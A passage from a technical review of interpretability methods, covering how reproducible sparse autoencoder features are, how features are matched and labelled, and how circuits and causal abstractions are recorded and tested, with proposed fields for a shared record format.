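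Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate of agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had a similar decoder vector, regardless of the encoder, so the 75% isn't directly comparable to the 42% for Pythia. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

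The unstable features contributed less to reconstruction and prediction. But together they covered much the same subspace in each run, which suggests that the dictionaries often divide one region of activation space in different ways. For such features, a record of the subspace might be more reproducible than a record of any single direction. The reappearance rate would be a useful field for the other features.

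### Splitting, composition and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity using dictionaries of different sizes.

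The completeness test used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. It inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse probably duplicated information already there. For GPT-2, a maximum cosine similarity below 0.7 to the smaller dictionary's features was a good sign that a feature was new. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features had low similarity to everything in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of about 0.3.

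To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second autoencoder's 2,304 "meta-features" split a feature for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with "E". Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

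Three effects make it hard to match dictionaries of different sizes:

- **Splitting** turns one broad feature into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that became separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.
- **Composition** merges several features into one. A small dictionary might have three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine coloured shapes such as "blue square". Training rewards this because one active feature is sparser than two.
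- **Absorption** leaves gaps in a general feature. A feature for words that start with "L" may stay silent on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature has taken over that case.

Absorption can make a feature labelled "starts with L" fail to fire on some words that start with L, even though the label fits every example where it does fire. Two dictionaries might each have a feature with that label but miss different words. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of the differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their MLP dictionaries, although they caution that researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream.

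### Using neurons instead

Neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the model. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons also make better units for circuits than most researchers assume. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where each number mixes contributions from many hidden units, but Arora and colleagues used the hidden units, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a different method to estimate each neuron's importance. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly matching the sparse-autoencoder circuits.

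The neuron name `L23/N8079-` gives the layer, the index and the sign of the activation. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

But the circuits are still too large to read. For one question about Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand. People want to cite findings about a group, such as "say a capital", so each group needs its own identifier and a list of its members. Neuron numbers also have no meaning in a different model.

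*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. This seems right for a shared record too, because a schema that accepted only neurons or only features would fix that choice before there was evidence for it.

### When two matching measures disagree

The usual measure for matching features is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors:

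cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

It requires only the weights, but both dictionaries must describe the same activation space. The main alternative is to run the same text through both dictionaries and correlate the activations a and b:

corr(a, b) = Σ(a_t − ā)(b_t − b̄) / √(Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(b_t − b̄)²)

Here t runs over tokens, and ā and b̄ are averages. This also works between models, provided that researchers can align the tokens.

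Decoder similarity compares what two features add to the network. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains, it doesn't test whether they fire on the same tokens. The reverse problem affects correlation, because features can fire together and add different things. Li combines both considerations in an error score:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcs

where c is the decoder similarity, s is the cosine similarity of the activations (without subtracting their averages), and r is the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The score is 0 if the two features make identical contributions and 1 if the second contributes nothing.

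In this invented example, feature A comes from one dictionary, and B, C and D are candidates from another.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Activations on four tokens | Cosine with A | Correlation with A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3, 4, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 0, 0, 4, 3 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 2.00 |
| C | (0.28, 0.96) | 3, 4, 0, 0 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
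| D | (1, 0) | 6, 8, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When compared with A, B scores higher than C on decoder similarity but lower on correlation. D scores perfectly on both measures, but it is twice as strong as A, so removing D instead of A would remove twice as much.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity often agree. For one pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity among features with a cosine above 0.5. But Li's experiments on image models show that features with similar directions can still affect the output differently. He removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs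 passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7.

Li's error score correctly predicted these results for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One pair still passed on the error score but failed at the output when tested on new images, so an intervention remains the stronger test. These pass rates may not apply to language models, and Li trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images.

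### A shared number or a scored correspondence

One way to avoid matching is to train a single dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of feature numbers. About half the time during training, all four models are used together to select which features should be active for a piece of text. The rest of the time, one model chosen at random determines the selection for all four. Each model's feature activations must also help to reconstruct the other models' activations. This training pushes feature 500, for example, towards the same meaning in all four models.

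The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explained. Its activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The researchers could also add a new model without changing the existing features, so a label written once could apply to models released later.

But a feature with the same number in different models may not do the same thing in each. Scores for how well labels described when features fire had correlations of around 0.9 between models, while the correlation for the features' effects on the output was 0.48. The dictionary also still splits some features, with two separate ones for "United". And a new shared dictionary can't identify features in the many dictionaries that researchers have already used.

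A correspondence is a more flexible solution. It leaves both original identifiers alone and records a scored claim about how the components are related. It would need these fields:

- the full identifiers of both components, or of every component if one feature has split into several
- the type of relation, such as "same role", "splits into" or "partly overlaps"
- each similarity measure and its value, with the text or images used
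- how the researchers chose the partner, since a nearest neighbour may not be part of the best one-to-one pairing
- the result of any intervention that tested the match

The chosen partner and the similarity score need separate fields. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that encoder and decoder matching can select the same partner even when both similarities are only moderate. Storing the actual score also matters because thresholds differ between studies. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma.

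Recording scores also prevents an error that shared numbers can cause. If features A and B have a cosine of 0.8, and so do B and C, both pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, but the cosine between A and C can be as low as 0.28. A database that merged every matching pair under one number would treat A and C as the same feature.

Correspondences can also cover components without decoder vectors, such as attention heads. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small and head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium write to residual streams of different widths, so their output directions can't be compared directly. A researcher could still record the relation as "partly overlaps" and note that both heads suppress a name but differ in which names they attend to.

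## Describing what a component responds to

An identifier such as `gpt2-small@8-res_fs3072-jb:46` specifies which feature a record describes, but a reader needs a label to learn what the feature does. Authors can write the label as free text, choose it from a fixed vocabulary, or compose it in a formal language.

### One feature in three forms

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-2 small feature that fires on times followed by "p.m." The table shows the paper's free-text and formal labels for the feature, with an invented vocabulary term between them.

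| Form | Label | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" | Whether the text must contain "p.m." |
| Fixed vocabulary | `time of day` | Everything narrower than the term |
| Formal language | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | Whether "PM" also counts |

Free text can express any finding, but people interpret it differently. Boggust and colleagues asked people to write phrases that would activate one feature. Everyone who saw the formal label included "p.m.", but one person who saw the free-text label took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

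A vocabulary term makes records easy to match but hides differences between components, as with the backup name movers. Here `time of day` would also cover a feature that fires on "noon". Somebody has to extend the vocabulary whenever a feature doesn't fit any existing term. A vocabulary made for one kind of network also doesn't work well for others. For example, Chouman and colleagues changed the vocabulary of their Manifestation Units when they tested them on GPT-2.

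The formal language standardises the structure of labels more than their wording. The formal label specifies the order of the parts and the exact string, but the word "time" inside it is still free text, and another author might write `[:field clock time:]`.

### From activating examples to a sentence

Neuronpedia holds far too many labels for people to write by hand, so language models write them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a procedure that later work has mostly kept:

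1. Run the model on 64-token fragments of web text, and rescale the feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and show five of them to GPT-4 with the activation of each token.
3. Ask GPT-4 what makes the feature fire. Its answer becomes the label.
4. Give the label to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activation of each token in a mix of high-activation and random fragments.
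5. Correlate the predictions with the real activations to get the label's score.

This way of scoring is called simulation. In detection, a simpler test, a language model judge uses only the label to decide which excerpts would activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Boggust and colleagues report both as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating examples the judge accepts and the share of other examples it rejects. If the judge accepts 9 out of 10 activating examples and rejects 7 out of 10 others, the score is 0.8.

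The same label can score well on one test and badly on another. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily tell marked links from marked ordinary text, but simulation also required it to work out which part of each link activated the feature. Across features, detection and simulation scores correlated at only about 0.45. A record therefore needs to name the test that produced each score.

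### Why a poor label can score well

*DECODE* (2026) points out that nobody has a correct set of labels to compare against, and that when a label fails, the fault may lie with the autoencoder, the model that wrote the label, or the metric.

The choice of test texts can also hide a fault in a label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into text-matching patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also notes that "stop" can score highly as the label of a feature for "don't stop".

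Random inactive texts rarely expose such mistakes, because most of them contain neither "stop" nor "don't stop". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the test harder by including, for each feature, as many as 50 texts on which that feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder vector is active. It also takes the test texts from different articles than those used to write the label, and uses one model to write labels and another to judge them.

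*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that labels which held in well-represented languages often failed in Serbian, with miss rates up to four times the baseline within a language. Miss rates also differed by a factor of up to 1.35 between Cyrillic and Latin versions of the same Serbian content. Readers can't tell this from a label, so the record has to list the languages of the test texts.

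### Precision and sensitivity

If a text fits the label but the feature stays silent, the label may be too broad, or the feature may fire unreliably. Two quantities help to describe the problem:

precision = P(text fits the label | feature fires)

sensitivity = P(feature fires | text fits the label)

Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" fires on 40 of 100 harmful requests and on 10 other texts. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, but its sensitivity is only 40%. Top activating examples can't reveal the low sensitivity, because the feature fires on all of them.

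Some papers swap these terms because they treat the label as a prediction of when the feature fires, which makes the 40% the label's precision and the 80% its recall. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the terms this way when it says that automatic labels have high recall and low precision. A field called `precision` could therefore hold either number unless the schema defines the term.

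Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a feature's reliability without using its label, so that a poor label isn't mistaken for an unreliable feature. They show a language model 15 excerpts that activate the feature and ask it for 10 new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

Of 2,061 features tested from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test. Of those 1,347, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

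Poor imitations by the language model could have caused the low figures, so the researchers ran a blind check with human annotators. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to be caused mostly by the features, not by poor imitations.

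Ten texts per feature is a small sample, though. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance, so the 23 very low scores are better evidence than the 82. Tian and colleagues also excluded most of the features they had sampled, because those features were rare or needed long contexts.

Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

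### What activates a feature and what it causes

A label based on activating texts describes a feature's input. The Neuronpedia method that Lin introduced also gives the labelling model the tokens the feature most promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations, so that the label can capture the feature's output. For one Gemma feature, an older method had produced a label that mixed locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label was "cities".

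The label "say 8", from the same method, has weaker support. The tokens that the feature most promoted were unrelated to the number 8. The label came from the text, where an "8" followed every top activation. This shows that the feature fires before an 8, but not that it helps to produce one. It might help through later layers, but only an intervention could establish that.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observation can't generally settle the matter. To a first approximation, the average effect of an intervention is

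α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H is the network's activations, Δ(H) is the change a researcher makes to them, and ∇F(H) is the sensitivity of the output to each activation. Ordinary texts reveal F only for the activations that those texts produce. An intervention can push the activations in a direction that never occurs naturally, where two functions that agree on every observed text may differ.

Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests are consistent with it. When removing a single feature had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared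 with 17% to 35% for linear probes fitted to observed activations. The probes were at a disadvantage because they read only the last token position, so they predicted no change for a feature that never fired there.

A record therefore needs to keep a label for the input separate from a label for the effect.

### Semantic regexes

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that software uses to find text. Boggust and colleagues extended the idea to meanings in a language for describing features. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added to the language whenever a recurring pattern required it. The language has three primitives (symbol, lexeme and field) and several modifiers.

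| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence with an optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

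A vertical bar means "or", so `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either word.

To generate a label, Boggust and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini a short definition of the language, some worked examples and the feature's ten strongest activating texts. The model writes a brief explanation and then the semantic regex. They compared the results with two free-text methods, `token-act-pair` and `max-acts`, on 100 features per layer from one GPT-2 small dictionary and two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. These are the average results for GPT-2 small:

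| Measure | `token-act-pair` | `max-acts` | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: do texts written from the label activate the feature? | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Purity: does the label rank activating texts above others? | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness: does the label fit text generated with the feature amplified? | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
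| Identical labels from different samples of examples | 12.2% | 0.0% | 33.6% |

Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text seems too generous. They compared the two on six measures and three dictionaries, and could show that semantic regexes were no more than 5% worse in only five of the 18 combinations. Semantic regexes do about as well as `max-acts` on clarity, but worse on detection, fuzzing and purity. The judge was far better at English than at the new language, which might explain some of the gap. But when the stronger GPT-4o was both writer and judge, purity was still lower for semantic regexes (0.74) than for `max-acts` (0.86).

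Semantic regexes more clearly improve consistency. For example, two Gemma features in different layers that fire on "Advertisement" had different free-text labels, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but identical semantic regexes. However, two samples of examples for the same feature produced different semantic regexes about two thirds of the time, so searching for exact matches would still miss most duplicates.

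A program can also count the parts of a formal label. Across 1,000 features from each layer, the average number of parts rose in later layers, with fields becoming more common and lexemes rarer. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence that later features are more complex. However, a feature that responds to several unrelated things also gets a long label, so the count may partly measure polysemanticity.

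In one study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' own institution used a feature's label to write phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, semantic regexes worked as well as or better than the longer free-text labels. One exception was a feature for days of the week in full sentences. Given only `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

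Some of what the language can't express is deliberate, to keep it simple. It doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit". Other gaps are harder to fill:

- It has no notion of strength. `[:field musician:]` fits a feature for famous musicians, but wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it strongly.
- It describes inputs, not effects, so it has no expression for "say 8".
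- It has no variables, so it can't formally describe a duplicate token head, which responds to any name that has occurred before. An author could write "repeated name" inside a context, but that would be free text again.
- Features that respond to many unrelated things get long lists of alternatives that explain nothing.

### Labelling the nodes of an attribution graph

A graph also needs labels for groups of features, or supernodes. In the simplest approach, from Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini labels each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then uses the labels of the 50 most influential features to form groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups.

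Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's label, a language model had to pick which of ten feature labels belonged to the group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% for the human groups. This test favours the automatic method, which forms groups from the feature labels alone, while people also use other evidence. When the model had to pick out activating texts instead, the scores were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.8%.

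The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is "Texas". Suppressing those groups lowered the probability of the right answer. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use a fixed vocabulary of roles. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, and fixed rules assign each feature a role from its activations on them:

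- **Semantic-Dictionary:** it fires on the same content word each time, such as "Texas".
- **Semantic-Concept:** it fires on several related content words.
- **Relationship:** it fires weakly across much of the prompt.
- **Say-X:** it fires on function words such as "is" just before a particular content word.

For instance, one feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt, which suggested a feature for that verb. On the other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "Say (capital)".

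A reader can trace every role to a threshold. For example, a feature is Semantic-Dictionary if it has only one peak token and peaks on it in at least 80% of the prompts. But Birardi and Paulo didn't measure how much the results depend on these thresholds, and their English list of function words doesn't transfer cleanly to French.

They tested the labels by swapping concepts. For each of 49 other states, they suppressed that state's features, amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". It did for 40 states when they chose features using automatic labels, and for 38 when they used the human labels for the Dallas graph. Choosing features at random never worked, and choosing the most influential ones worked for at most six states. The automatic labels therefore identify features that matter, but a difference of two states doesn't show that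 they are better than the human ones. Success varied by subject, from 77.8% of swaps between books to 18.9% of swaps between paintings.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, give each group of neurons separate labels for input and effect. For a neuron with activation m, they compute

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to candidate output j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

where xᵢ is the encoding of token i and yⱼ is the logit of output j. This can trace an activation to distant words, which matters because the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The pipeline groups neurons with similar values of both kinds, and language models write and score a label for each.

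On the Dallas question, automatic labels for inputs scored about the same as an expert's (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779). Automatic labels for effects scored much higher than the expert's (0.812 against 0.648). But the automatic figure is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score, so some of the advantage comes from selection. Interventions provide independent support for the labels. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

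A second experiment, on prompts that elicit harmful medical advice, shows how easily free-text descriptions become inconsistent. The results table labels one group "urgent medication reminders", while the discussion calls the same group "medical pronouns" and suggests that it handles general instruction-following.

### Fields for a label

A component may have several labels, so a record should hold a list of them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), for example, used 49 features with 105 Neuronpedia labels between them. Each entry in the list would need these fields:

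| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Input or effect |
| Text | A free-text description |
| Formal description (optional) | The expression, with the name and version of its language or vocabulary |
| Labelling method | The procedure, the model or person that wrote the label, and the evidence they saw |
| Score | The test, the value and the judge |
| Test data | The source and language of the texts, how many were active and inactive, and how the researchers chose them |

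The format should require a free-text description, because free text is the only form that works for every component, including attention heads. A formal description should be optional because it doesn't work for some components. A label's score should also be optional, but the format should require test data with any score.

Software that checks a score should allow for small differences. When *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* repeated some predictions on identical inputs, fewer than 10% of the values for single tokens matched exactly, although the old and new values had a correlation of at least 0.995. The list should exclude sensitivity measured by Tian and colleagues' method, because that sensitivity describes the feature and doesn't change when somebody rewrites the label.

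## Recording a circuit and the evidence for it

A circuit is a claim about how several components together produce a behaviour, unlike a label, which describes one component. The claim is incomplete without the behaviour, the inputs it applies to and the metric for success. For instance, readers can't check a list of 26 heads in GPT-2 small without the IOI sentences and the logit difference.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the notation F_D(M, C), where M is the model, drawn as a graph of components and the flow of information between them, C is a subgraph of M, and F is a metric that compares the two on a dataset D. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, also require a circuit to contain at least one path from an input to an output, which rules out a list of important heads alone.

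### Testing one component, then the whole set

Researchers often find candidate components with activation patching. Lan and colleagues score component k as

Δ_F(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour and the "corrupted" prompt doesn't. If restoring one head's clean activation in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 0.5, that head scores 1.5.

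The IOI experiments worked in the other direction, by damaging a normal run. The direction matters, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains, because each can miss components that the other finds. Suppose that components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Output | Damage A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (needs both) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
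| A or B (needs either) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

If the output needs both components, A and B, restoring A alone won't recover it, so a study that only restores activations will wrongly find that A doesn't matter. A study that only damages components will make the same mistake if either one is enough, because B still produces the output when A is damaged.

A high score for every component doesn't show that the circuit is free of passengers. Lan and colleagues therefore add a minimality condition:

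for every k in C: F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C)

Here F has to be an error, so that a rise in F when any member is removed means the circuit got worse. In the patching score, F was something like a logit difference, where higher is better. A program that received only the letter F could misinterpret one of the two, so the schema should require a field stating whether higher or lower values are better. The strict inequality is also too easy to satisfy, because removing a useless head can raise the error slightly by chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues use a preset tolerance instead, which is more practical as long as authors record it.

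### Four meanings of an arrow

An arrow between two components in a circuit diagram can stand for any of at least four quantities. In an invented example, feature u feeds into feature t with a connection strength of 0.5. On one prompt, u has an activation of 6 and t's other inputs add up to −2. Feature t outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

| Edge type | Value | Meaning | Extra information needed |
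|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | Change in t's input per unit of u | Model and dictionary |
| Correlation | 0.1 | How far u and t rise and fall together | Texts |
| Linear attribution | 3 | What u adds to t's input on this prompt | Prompt and replacement model |
| Measured causal effect | 1 | Fall in t's activation when a researcher removes u | Prompt, replacement value and route of the effect |

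All four numbers are correct, but they aren't interchangeable. The attribution is three times the measured effect because removing u lowers t's input from 1 to −2, but t's activation can't fall below zero. The correlation is low because t's other inputs usually determine whether it fires.

The links in an attribution graph are linear attributions within a replacement model. In a joint article by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs circuit hypotheses, which researchers then validate and refine with interventions.

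*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) gives some idea of how far the hypotheses can be trusted. Friedman and Song edited facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and selected the features whose activations changed. They then amplified or suppressed these features in the unedited model, and did the same with features chosen by influence, which combines the graph's attributions along every path to the answer. The two selections worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer (changes of −42.4 and −41.3 in the answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit), but influence did much worse for promoting the new one (5.90 against 9.98). These figures are for the top 5% of features and at most 24 edits.

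Intervening on a single feature rarely changed the answer much, so the useful causal results came from intervening on groups of features. A schema that attached interventions only to individual edges could not record those results.

### Causal abstraction

Typed edges show which components affect which others, but not what the circuit computes. Causal abstraction is the most exact way to state the computation. The researcher writes a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with explicit variables, and assigns each variable to a group of components. A map converts each group's activations into a value of its variable. The researcher may leave some components unassigned.

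*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the formal requirement. For every allowed intervention I,

τ(network after I) = high-level model after ω(I)

where τ translates the network's state and ω translates the intervention. In other words, changing the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

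Researchers can't usually check every intervention, so they report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). They run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy the activations that represent one variable from the source run into the base run. IIA is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

This example uses a task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The network receives four items. V1 is true if the first two items match, and V2 is true if the last two match. The network has to output "true" if V1 and V2 are equal. The letters and the network's outputs below are invented.

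| Base | Source | V1, from source | V2, from base | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | D E F F | No | No | True | True |
| A A B B | D E F F | No | Yes | False | False |
| A B C D | E E F G | Yes | No | False | True |
| A B C C | D D E F | Yes | Yes | True | True |

The network matches the prediction in three of four swaps, so IIA is 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.5, so a record should include the chance level. The first and last rows are the most informative because the base and the source each give "false" on their own, but the swap should give "true". Components that only carried the final answer would fail these tests.

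A record of this finding would contain the algorithm (preferably as runnable code), the components assigned to each variable, the map and the swaps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that agreement between the two models doesn't show where the network represents each variable, so the assignment needs its own field.

Two records can also describe one behaviour at different levels without contradicting each other. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues use an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm does not include name movers, but it is consistent with a circuit that does.

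### Many circuits can fit one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA.

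Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example of why this happens. Components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all match the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out A and B together, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

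Intervening on single components solves this problem. If A is set to 0 when X is 1, the full network still outputs 1 through B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. If A is set to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the network in both tests. IOI's name movers and their backups pose a similar problem, so a record should include tests on single components and on groups, as well as a score for the whole circuit.

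It is less clear how much this matters for language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

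The method can also affect which algorithm a researcher finds. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models add numbers using a helix-like representation and trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition seem to show features that act like entries in a lookup table. The researchers suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometric structure because their training doesn't reward preserving it.

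Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation might not need to be unique if it only has to predict the model's behaviour or help control it. This seems reasonable for a developer who wants to suppress one behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the model will use the same mechanism on new inputs. A shared format can serve both if it lets several circuits refer to one behaviour, and if each record states its purpose and the alternatives its authors tried.

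### Maps that can fit almost anything

Sutter and colleagues raise a more basic objection to causal abstraction. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map between activations and variables can be. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

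The proof relies on the fact that a powerful enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and return new activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. Using a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues matched the ABAB-ABBA algorithm to untrained language models with random weights, and reached an IIA of 100%. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that hadn't learned the IOI task. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

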